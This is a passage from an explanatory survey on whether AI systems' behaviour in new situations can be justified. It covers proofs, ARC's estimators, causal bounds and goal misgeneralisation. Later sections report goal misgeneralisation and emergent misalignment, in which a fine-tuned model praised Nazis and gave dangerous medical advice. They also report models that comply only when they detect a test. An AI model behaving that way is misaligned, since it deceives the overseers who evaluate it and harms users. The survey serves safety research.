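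Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 proof strategies that relied on this explanation to different degrees. Each strategy calculates a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, using the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something open.

| Proof | Operations needed | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | About 34 million | 95.3% |
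| Use all of it | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof saves work by checking only sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network of this type is right about all the simple sequences related to a more complicated one, it must be right about the complicated one too. The shortest proofs also replace parts of the network with simpler approximations. These proofs gave better guarantees when the explanation fitted the network more closely, so the guarantee measures how good the explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess any causal explanation of a network, whatever method produced it.

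Gross and other co-authors later applied the approach to networks that compute the combined result of two rearrangements of five objects. The proof ran three times as fast as trying every case and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The speedup was much smaller than in the earlier work, and the task was still tiny.

The main difficulty is that small errors add up. Gross and colleagues could approximate the matrix that controls attention with little error. But when they approximated each of its component matrices and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. The same thing would happen in a deep network. If an error could grow by 10% in each of 40 layers, a proof would have to allow for it growing 45-fold, even if the errors mostly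 cancel out. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel.

Unlike most bounds from learning theory, these proofs concern one specific network, and they cover sequences that the network never saw in training. But every input is four numbers between 0 and 63, and the right answer is easy to state. For a car approaching roadworks, the range of situations and the right decision are both much harder to specify.

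### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a way to extend proofs from a system's outputs to their consequences. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves either that the system meets the specification or that its probability of failing to do so is below some limit, assuming the world model is right.

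For the maintenance robot, the world model might cover the building, the machines and how people move around. The specification might be that nobody gets hurt, and the verifier might prove that the chance of an injury is below one in a million per day.

These components correspond closely to what any justification needs: an assumption about the situations, a standard, and something that connects this particular system to both. A proof is about the strongest connection possible, but the justification then depends almost entirely on the assumption. If Layzell had written a world model for one of his oscillators, it would not have included the soldering iron on the next bench. A verifier might then have correctly proved that the oscillator never stops in the world the model describes, but the unanticipated situation would remain as an error in the world model.

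Supporters of the proposal can fairly reply that people can inspect a written world model, test it and reuse it for many systems, so they only have to correct each error once. The model can also leave some things unspecified, as infra-Bayesian hypotheses do, instead of making confident predictions about everything. And a monitor can hand control to a simple backup when observations contradict the model. These measures would help, but the backup must be safe in the situation that the model got wrong, and observations must contradict the model before the damage is done. Writing down the model's assumptions makes them easier to criticise, but it gives no reason to think the model is complete.

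Until recently, the labour of writing proofs looked like at least as big an objection. AI systems now write very long proofs that a computer checks line by line. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that worked on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

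This makes the choice of statement more important. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes "the robot never enters a region marked as occupied", but not that every region with a person in it gets marked. Skill at finding proofs also can't help if a statement has no proof short enough to write down. Gross and colleagues fear this is the case for networks whose errors cancel for no simple reason.

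### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, wants an explanation but would not require a proof. A proof has to hold in the worst case for everything it leaves open. ARC would instead assume that unexplained quantities are unrelated until someone finds a reason they are related, and accept that the result is only an estimate.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a system causes a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds in one case in a million. If the system's structure indicates that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. About 3 million samples would be enough to estimate the three probabilities, but a tester who waited for a catastrophe would need around 10¹⁸. If the conditions turn out to be related, the estimate could be far too low.

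ARC's central conjecture is the *matching sampling principle*. Sampling is the usual way to estimate a network's average output, and the average of 1/ε² random samples has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The conjecture is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that allows a *mechanistic* estimator to do at least as well in about the same computing time:

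average of (estimate − true value)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

The average on the left is over many randomly chosen questions about the network. Otherwise, the explanation could just contain the answer to one question.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is that an estimator may never assume that inputs it hasn't tried resemble those it has. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and an initial analysis suggests an average output of 0. The estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator must give 100 ÷ 2ⁿ until it has an explanation of why the output is 1. The rule forbids the inference that failed for Layzell's oscillators, that a circuit would keep working because it had worked every time before, though it seems perverse if the aim is to make a quick guess.

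ARC intends its explanations for an algorithm that would turn them into estimates, not for people. It expects them to be about as large as the networks and just as hard to read. It also wants to build each explanation during training, as the network acquires its structure. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could learn anything from its code in a practical amount of time except what the program does. ARC argues that if a network ended up like this, analyzing the finished weights would be hopeless, but a record of how training produced them might still help. Thompson and Layzell examined their circuit's ancestors for a similar reason.

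### What ARC's methods can do so far

In 2025 ARC found mechanistic methods that compete with sampling on several problems with random structure, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. Its main result since then, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), is about neural networks in which each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and replaces any negative result with zero.

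Their method follows a whole distribution of inputs through the network without running any particular input. For example, if the sum entering a neuron follows a standard bell curve, the neuron's average output is exactly 1 ÷ √(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average from 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006. To link the layers, the method tracks averages and how pairs of neurons vary together. With more computation, it also tracks higher-order statistics that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

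Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, a version of this method beats sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof is for neurons with polynomial responses, but the experiments used the type described above. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, and with the same amount of computing, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

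The results for rare events matter most for safety. When an event's probability is below 1 in *N*, estimating it from *N* samples is worse than guessing zero. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples, the new method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. It did better than the alternatives down to probabilities nearly 100 times lower than that.

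An accurate estimate of how often a rare event occurs can help when conditions change. If a dangerous response happens once in a million cases during testing, and new conditions make its trigger 1,000 times as common, it will happen once in a thousand cases. A developer who relied only on sampling would probably never have seen it. Wu and colleagues hope that developers will eventually train networks directly against such estimates. In a small demonstration, they successfully trained one network to imitate another this way, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

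All these networks had random weights. Trained networks have much more structure, and explaining them becomes difficult at a very small size. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers fully explained one with 10 parameters that handles two numbers, and needed only a handful of operations to estimate that it fails about once in 13,000 cases. They think they more or less understand one with 32 parameters.

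By studying a network with 432 parameters, which handles ten numbers, the researchers learned a good way to do its task but did not fully understand how the network itself does it. They found neurons that keep track of the largest number so far, and others that do the same while leaving out one input. Using this idea, they built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But they could not use what they knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy well, and they would regard such an estimate as a major breakthrough.

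ARC's own methods break down as depth grows, even for random networks, so in 2026 it set up a public contest for better ones, with at least $100,000 in prizes. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each and closed to submissions on 17 October.

Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, and he gives this less than an even chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a good chance this will be clear within 6 to 12 months. A 432-parameter network is still unexplained,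 so even 10% looks optimistic for systems with trillions of parameters, though an automatic method could improve much faster than analysis by hand.

### Facts that are not in the network

A researcher who left ARC in early 2025 has published several objections to the programme. His main objection is that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of an American election, but the model contains only the resulting association. An explanation of the network has to accept some facts like this unexplained. But if it may also accept "the model behaves well when people ask it to" unexplained, it is useless for safety.

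Explaining too much would also be bad. A model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. An automatic search for explanations could use up all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the dangerous parts of the model.

ARC's answer by 2026 was to separate facts about the data from the computation the network performs on them. It would learn the facts by ordinary observation and explain the computation completely. Observation could establish a simple fact, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". The claim "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts would have to derive it from something else. ARC adds that sampling is safer for facts about the world than for facts about a model, because training may have shaped the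 model to fool its testers and nobody has shaped the world to do that.

The distinction is sensible, and it weakens the objection. But ARC has done very little work on real data, and it says it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of extracting structure and using it to improve an estimate.

Someone also has to ask an estimator the right question. Christiano's example is a chess program that stops trying to win in certain situations. The estimator would never report that the program isn't trying, but if someone asked how likely the program was to win, the estimate would drop in those situations, since the explanation has to include whatever causes the losses. For a more general system, he suggests asking how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. He concedes that this would miss harm that an investigation could not uncover.

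Hardware faults aside, the world can affect a neural network only through its inputs. This is an important advantage over Layzell's circuits in unanticipated situations, because a soldering iron could affect an oscillator by a route that nobody knew existed. ARC proposes to search for inputs that make a catastrophe likely, and such a search could find situations nobody had thought of. But the right response may depend on facts that the input doesn't reveal, as with the robot's fault light, and even a perfect explanation of the network can't supply them.

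### Do today's tools improve predictions?

Developers already use less ambitious tools to study language models. Many of these convert a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, into something people can interpret. If a tool shows why a model did something, it should help predict what the model would do if that reason were absent.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an automated system called CHIVE. It collects 30 responses from a model to each of many prompts and picks out unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then proposes a cause and runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, the model Gemma made a coding error, apparently because two parameters had misleading names. If so, renaming them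 should prevent the error.

The experiments' results served as the correct answers for a prediction test. An AI predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original exchange and estimated whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also make up to five queries to one of three tools that read the target model's activations. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models or any of the three families of predictor, even after attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better.

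The tools sometimes helped. In the Gemma case, the output of one tool indicated that the model was probably generating a whole number between the two parameters, which pointed to the correct cause. In other cases, the tools missed what mattered or misled the predictor. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the text, but almost never indicated whether one caused the other.

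Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, point out that most of the behaviours were simple, and that the tools may do better on sophisticated ones such as attempts to fool a grader. They also note that Anthropic uses such tools mainly where nobody can check the answer by running the model again. They acknowledge that the tools' failure where people can check them is not encouraging. Still, the result has little bearing on ARC's programme, which aims for complete explanations that produce numerical estimates, not readable descriptions of a few activations.

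It fits well with the tone discriminator case. Thompson and Layzell learned little from watching their circuit run, and much more from clamping cells, rebuilding the circuit and feeding it single pulses. Karvonen and colleagues likewise recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive, and ideally confirming them by changing the prompt or the activations.

They also had more success with a method that requires no explanation. They used the results of the experiments to train two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change the models' own behaviour. Both improved substantially, even at predicting whether removing a hint from the prompt would change their answers, a setting left out of the training. A developer could use such predictions to decide which situations to test next. But the predictor is itself a trained system, so anyone who relies on it in an unfamiliar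 situation needs a reason to expect it to work there.

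## Whether behaviour in known situations settles behaviour in new ones

The five views differ on two questions. The first is whether a system's behaviour in familiar situations determines what it will do in unfamiliar ones. Anyone who relies on tests or a record of success must assume that it largely does, because their evidence comes from familiar situations. Those who want an explanation of the mechanism expect that it does not, because systems with different mechanisms can behave identically until conditions change.

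Bellot and colleagues work out, with unusual precision, which decisions an observer can still rule out when the environment changes. The theorems that recover a world model from success at many goals assume a fixed environment.

### What the observer knows

The agent in their framework has an internal causal model and always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer knows what the agent values and has watched for long enough to know how often each outcome follows each decision, but can't look inside the agent.

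The agent is *grounded* in an environment if, for every decision, its model gives the correct probabilities for everything the observer can measure there. Assuming this helps the observer, because it rules out agents that are wrong about familiar conditions. But many causal models can give the same probabilities in the familiar environment, and the agent could have any of them.

After a change, the agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision. To rule out a decision, the observer must find an alternative that is better in every compatible model. The agent is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

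### Two models that fit the same records

In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, but the records show only each patient's blood pressure, the treatment, and whether it worked. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which keeps their blood pressure high. In causal notation, this intervention is do(pressure = high).

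The table shows which treatments work for each type, first in ordinary conditions and then with the second drug, according to two different models.

| Type | Ordinary blood pressure | Works in ordinary conditions | Works with second drug, model 1 | Works with second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | B | B | B |
| 2 | Normal | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Normal | A | B | A |
| 4 | High | Both | Both | Both |
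| 5 | Normal | Neither | B | A |

Both models fit the records perfectly, but they make different predictions for the second drug. Model 1 predicts that A will work for 20% of patients and B for 80%, while model 2 predicts 80% for A and 40% for B. A system with model 1 would choose B, and a system with model 2 would choose A. If model 1 is true, the system with model 2 has a regret of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

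### When an observer can rule something out

The second drug makes no difference to patients whose blood pressure was already high, so the old results still apply to them. For everyone else, either treatment might now always work or never work. Suppose a share *p* of past patients had high blood pressure, and a treatment worked for a fraction *s* of them. Its success rate after the change must lie between:

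*p* × *s* and *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is 0.4. B worked for all the patients with high blood pressure, so its success rate will be between 0.4 and 1. A worked for half of them, so its rate will be between 0.2 and 0.8. The *preference gap* is the expected utility of one decision minus that of another, according to the agent's model. The gap in favour of B could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of A could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The observer could rule out A if the first minimum were above zero, or B if the second were. Both are negative, so the system might choose either treatment.

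Bellot and colleagues' first theorem also covers agents that see some context *c*, such as the patient's age, before they decide. Let *z* be the value that the intervention sets, and let utility *Y* run from 0 to 1. P_d(*z*) is how often *z* occurred in the familiar environment under decision *d*, P_d(*c*, *z*) is how often *c* and *z* occurred together, and E_d[*Y* | *c*, *z*] is the average utility when they did. The observer can rule out a decision *e* if and only if, for some other decision *d*, lowest(*d*) is greater than highest(*e*), where:

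lowest(*d*) = E_d[*Y* | *c*, *z*] × P_d(*c*, *z*) ÷ (P_d(*c*, *z*) + 1 − P_d(*z*))

highest(*e*) = (E_e[*Y* | *c*, *z*] × P_e(*c*, *z*) + 1 − P_e(*z*)) ÷ (P_e(*c*, *z*) + 1 − P_e(*z*))

The terms 1 − P_d(*z*) and 1 − P_e(*z*) stand for past cases in which the variable had some other value. Both formulas assume that all of these cases would now show context *c*. The first assumes that they would turn out as badly as possible, and the second that they would turn out as well as possible. These limits are tight, so when the inequality fails for a pair of decisions, some compatible models rank the pair in one order and others in the opposite order.

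Sometimes the observer can rule out a choice in the new situation. Suppose that 90% of past patients had high blood pressure, and that B always worked for them and A never did. B's success rate after the change is at least 0.9 and A's is at most 0.1, so B's advantage is at least 0.8 and the observer can be sure that the system won't choose A. The real world is one of the models compatible with the records, so A is in fact the worse treatment, and in this case the observer can also be sure that the system will decide well.

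But the formula also implies that if the decision doesn't affect the variable that the intervention sets, the observer can't rule out anything unless the variable already had the new value in more than half of past cases. As that share falls towards zero, the lower limit on every preference gap falls towards −1, the lowest possible value. The theorem is therefore most useful when a change makes a common condition universal. If the soldering iron had always been on, even a perfect record of an agent's decisions wouldn't rule out any behaviour with the iron off.

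### Seeing, doing and imagining

This limit reflects a more general result about causation. Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of causal question: what we will see, what will happen if we do something, and what would have happened if we had done something else. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which states that for almost every causal model, knowing every answer to one kind of question leaves some questions of the next kind open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

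One of their examples uses two coin tosses per patient. In the first model, one coin determines whether a patient gets a treatment and the other whether they recover. In the second, a patient gets the treatment if the coins match and recovers if the first coin is heads. The treatment would also cure patients who toss tails and then heads, but they never get it because their coins don't match. In both models, half the patients get the treatment, and the recovery rate is 50% with or without it. If doctors treated everyone, the rate would stay at 50% in the first model but rise to 75% in the second.

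Similarly, the observer of the medical AI has records of what each treatment does, but nobody has ever set a patient's blood pressure from outside. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches much the same conclusion using a different mathematical definition of "almost every".

Training a system to predict observations does not necessarily teach it what interventions do. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes a family of systems in which a fixed-length description can answer every question about observations, but answering every question about interventions requires an amount of information that grows with the square of the number of variables.

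Causal inference is still possible. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that scientists often draw sound causal conclusions from observations by adding modest assumptions about which variables affect which. The theorem means those assumptions must come from a source other than the observations.

Beliefs about harm belong to Pearl's third kind of question. Bellot and colleagues define harm as the chance that a patient fails to recover but would have recovered under a default treatment. If the default works for a share *a* of patients and the chosen treatment for a share *b*, the agent's estimate of the harm can be anywhere from the larger of 0 and *a* − *b* to the smaller of *a* and 1 − *b*. In ordinary conditions, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the system might believe that choosing B over A harms nobody, or that it harms 40% of patients. (The formula printed in the paper doesn't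 match its definition of harm. It gives limits on the share of patients who would recover with either treatment, so if both cured 90%, it would put the harm at 80% to 90%.)

An observer can learn even less from behaviour about whether an agent is fair. Suppose a decision is fair if the person would have had the same expected utility had they belonged to a different group. Whatever the agent does, its estimate of the difference in expected utility could be anywhere in a range of width 1 that includes zero, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the agent means to be unfair, or that it believes it is close to being fair. Behaviour does set some limits under a narrower definition that changes only the person's group.

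### Goodman's emeralds

Someone who trusts testing might object that these theorems treat all compatible models equally, however contrived. Model 2 in the table is possible, but perhaps no sensible learning process would produce it.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 why it is hard to turn this objection into a rule. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. All the emeralds observed so far are both green and grue, so the evidence fits both descriptions equally well. But emeralds first observed after that date can't be both, because a grue one would be blue.

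Whether a definition needs to mention a date depends on which terms one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject it. Suppose "bleen" means blue if observed before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green". Goodman proposed preferring the terms that people have relied on most in past predictions.

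That may work for people who share a language and a history. It helps less with a circuit or a neural network, which has its own tendencies to extend some patterns and not others. "Oscillates" and "oscillates while the iron is on" both fit the same record, and nothing in Layzell's search favoured circuits that fit the first description. The no-free-lunch theorem likewise implies that a preference among patterns must come from outside the examples. The objection to contrived models could still be right about a particular learning process, but then knowledge of that process justifies the prediction, which the system's record alone could not do.

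### Do systems choose what they think best?

The bounds depend on the agent always choosing the action that is best according to its own model. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested this with a language model that had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a small grid. They estimated its beliefs from its activations and its values from its choices. They then calculated how much less valuable each action was than the best one, given those beliefs and values.

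Over 3,194 decisions, the average loss was 0.47 when the model had to act immediately and 0.27 when it reasoned first. In three cases the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. These cases are fairly convincing evidence of inconsistency, but the averages are less so. Even when the model reasoned first, the estimated values predicted only 45% of its actions in new states, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four directions. Some of the apparent inconsistency may therefore come from poor estimates of its values.

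Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found much more consistency. They asked a range of language models about 500 cases in each of three areas: which patients to test for kidney disease, who was the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and how social science experiments would turn out. For each case, a model answered 16 differently worded questions, including requests for a probability, yes-or-no decisions and bets. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

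The predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the most capable models' answers. They remained accurate for a type of question or a whole area that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the link between beliefs and decisions. Weaker models were much less predictable.

This is the best evidence here for a positive answer, and it suggests that the assumption of consistent choice will become more accurate as models improve. But every prediction was based on the model's other answers about the same patient, game or experiment. The predictions therefore show that a capable model acts fairly consistently on its beliefs, but they don't show what it will believe after a change nobody has asked it about.

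The theorem also covers agents that are somewhat inconsistent. If an agent reliably avoids a decision only when an alternative is better by more than λ, the observer needs a preference gap above λ instead of above zero. The case with a gap of +0.8 would easily pass for a λ of 0.1. Bellot and colleagues also allow the agent's probabilities to be slightly wrong. When they allowed errors of up to 10 percentage points in the original example, the lower limits fell from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88.

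### If the observer is wrong about the goal

Uncertainty about what the agent values reduces the accuracy of predictions much more. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models playing personas with intended preferences. Its predictions of new choices improved when it estimated both the models' preferences and their decision errors, and were worse when it assumed the intended preferences and estimated only the errors. The models' choices therefore seem to have departed from the intended preferences in ways that decision errors alone don't explain.

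Bellot and colleagues consider a medical AI that uses its own definition of a successful treatment. If it counts at least 90% of real recoveries as successes, but nobody knows how it counts failures, the two lower limits in the original example fall to −0.64 and −0.82.

The same uncertainty would prevent the observer from ruling out A even in the favourable case in which 90% of past patients had high blood pressure. Because the system might count every one of A's failures as a success, the lower limit on the gap in favour of B falls from +0.8 to −0.19. If the observer also knew that the system counts at most 10% of failures as successes, the limit would recover to +0.62. The observer therefore needs to know that the system judges bad outcomes to be bad, as well as good ones to be good.

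### If nobody can describe the change

The first theorem also requires someone to specify which variable the intervention sets and to what value. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure will change, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the records contain.

Partial information helps a little. Suppose the hospital wants to use the system for older patients. The system is told that 90% of them have high blood pressure, but not why the rate is higher. For a patient with high blood pressure, the lower limits are −0.55 and −1, so the system might still choose either treatment.

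Even these results assume that the change affects a known set of variables. An unanticipated change, such as a signal from a nearby PC, may involve a variable that neither the observer nor the agent's model includes. The bounds also assume unlimited data and no feedback loops. For the most part, then, past behaviour can't settle whether a system will do well or badly in a fully unanticipated situation.

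### What would narrow the possibilities

Varied training can help a great deal. Suppose a change will raise patients' blood pressure and put them on a low-salt diet, and that under those conditions B always works and A never does. If both conditions already hold for 30% of patients at one hospital, the lower limit on the gap in favour of B is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the system is also grounded in a second hospital, where everyone is on the diet by order and 80% have high blood pressure, the limit rises to 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and the observer can rule out A.

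When the known situations are varied enough, Richens and Everitt's theorem applies, and an agent's low regret under enough interventions reveals its causal model. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, contrasts such an agent with a thermostat, which acts to reach its set temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. But, as with evolution, the condition that later changes has to be among those that varied earlier.

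Testers can also look inside the system. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if a system's behaviour can depend on signs that someone is testing it, a finite set of behavioural tests can't distinguish a system that always complies from one that complies only when it detects a test. This holds whether the dependence is a deliberate strategy or an accident of training. Santos-Grueiro concludes that testers need evidence beyond inputs and outputs.

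For the medical AI, such evidence might show whether its model resembles model 1 or model 2. But finding a belief inside a system doesn't show that the system acts on it. When Okcu and colleagues edited activations from which they could read information about the task, the edits had only a limited effect on the model's behaviour.

Knowing how the system was built can also rule out some of the compatible models. Suppose the developers designed the medical AI to assume that patients respond the same way whether their high blood pressure is natural or caused by a drug. In the records, B worked for all the patients with high blood pressure and A for half of them, so an observer who knew about this design could predict that the system would choose B. This would be a good prediction even if the assumption were medically wrong, in which case B might be the worse treatment.

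Nobody writes assumptions about operating conditions into an evolved circuit or most trained networks, but testers can still use a record of the selection process to find which conditions never varied, and so what to test first.

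## Whether goals carry over to new situations along with skill

When the engineers move to another building, the maintenance robot could fail by getting lost or by finding its way expertly to their old, empty office. In the second case, it still navigates well but is trying to reach a place instead of a person. AI researchers call the second failure *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it for a goal other than the intended one.

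The second question that divides the five views is whether goals carry over to new situations along with skill. Theorems about world models can't settle it, because they assume that an agent pursues whatever goal it is given. A more accurate score doesn't necessarily help either. Layzell's radio circuits scored well because his formula was too loose, but the robot's trainers may have rewarded it only for reaching an engineer. If the engineers were always in their office during training, a robot that looks for engineers and one that goes to the office would still earn the same reward.

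### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations that neural networks trained by trial and error can keep their skills in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. One demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

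An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. A later paper on the game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.1% of the altered levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The training levels had varied greatly in layout, but not in where the coin was. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the levels, agents became much better at going for it. This remedy requires changing few levels, but the designer has to know what to vary.

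In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this was a mistake depends on which one the designers intended.

These agents may not have goals at all. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest when the character was touching the end wall. But when the experimenters made the wall passable, the character walked through it all 114 times it got there. Its actions fitted the goal of moving right, while its estimates fitted reaching the wall, and neither goal involved the coin.

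Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define goal misgeneralization by behaviour. The system must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little tuning, but behave as if it were pursuing something else. In their main example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training a partner that knew the order often led the way. When they substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe the penalties it was receiving. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of skill.

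They found something similar in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten examples of a conversation in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. Gopher also did well on sums with one or three unknowns. But when asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it often replied "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first".

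Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how common such failures are. They also write that their framework can't predict which goal a system will learn. Langosco and colleagues suggest that systems tend to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended goal or that bring more frequent rewards. They mention the human taste for food and love as a substitute of this kind produced by evolution.

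### Training against the worst case

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when training can rule out the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse can score between 0 and 1 in a maze by reaching some cheese, which is in the top left corner in all but a share α of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner gets within α of the best possible average score. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it can stop at any policy that scores within ε of the best on average. If α is no larger than ε, training may produce the mouse that always runs to the corner.

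Now suppose the cheese is elsewhere in a share β of later mazes, and the mouse falls short by more than *C* in each of those. Its average shortfall is then more than:

β × *C*

If α and ε are both 1%, β is 100% and *C* is 0.9, a mouse can score within 0.01 of the best possible in training and more than 0.9 below the best possible afterwards.

Their remedy is to train for minimax regret, the standard under which the robot mixed its choices when it didn't know whether the engineers had moved. An adversary keeps choosing the mazes in which the mouse's regret is highest. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary chooses more of those mazes until the mouse learns to go for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the mouse can see the whole maze, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also scores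 within ε of the best possible on every mix of mazes the adversary can choose.

This guarantee is unusually attractive for unanticipated situations because nobody has to know in advance what the wrong goal might be. But it holds only if the adversary can produce the situations that expose the wrong goal, and the reward is correct in them. For example, an adversary that can only rearrange a maze can't test how the system behaves around a plugged-in soldering iron.

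Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of revealing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training went wrong in two of three games until that share reached about 10%, and in the third until about 1%. In the cheese game, every version of the new method already worked at 1%. The most advanced version worked in all three games at every share they tried.

That version calculated the exact best possible score in each level, which is practical only in simple games. When the same adversary had to estimate regret from the agent's best results, training with it worked less well than ordinary training in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests. The revealing levels had few chests, so the agent seldom scored well in them by chance, and the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done. When the training levels included no revealing ones, the method helped only if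 the adversary could create them by editing other levels.

### From insecure code to general malice

In the mazes, systems learned the wrong goal even though trainers rewarded the right behavior. Experiments with language models have tested how broadly a system generalizes bad behavior that trainers taught it deliberately. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning that it was insecure. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

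*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls. Models did not become broadly misaligned when they were trained on secure answers to the same requests, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain why misalignment spread. Like Goodman's emeralds, the original examples fit more than one description, such as "write insecure code" and "harm the user", and GPT-4o seems to have extended the broader one.

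The rate depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original 20% figure came from eight questions that the experimenters selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

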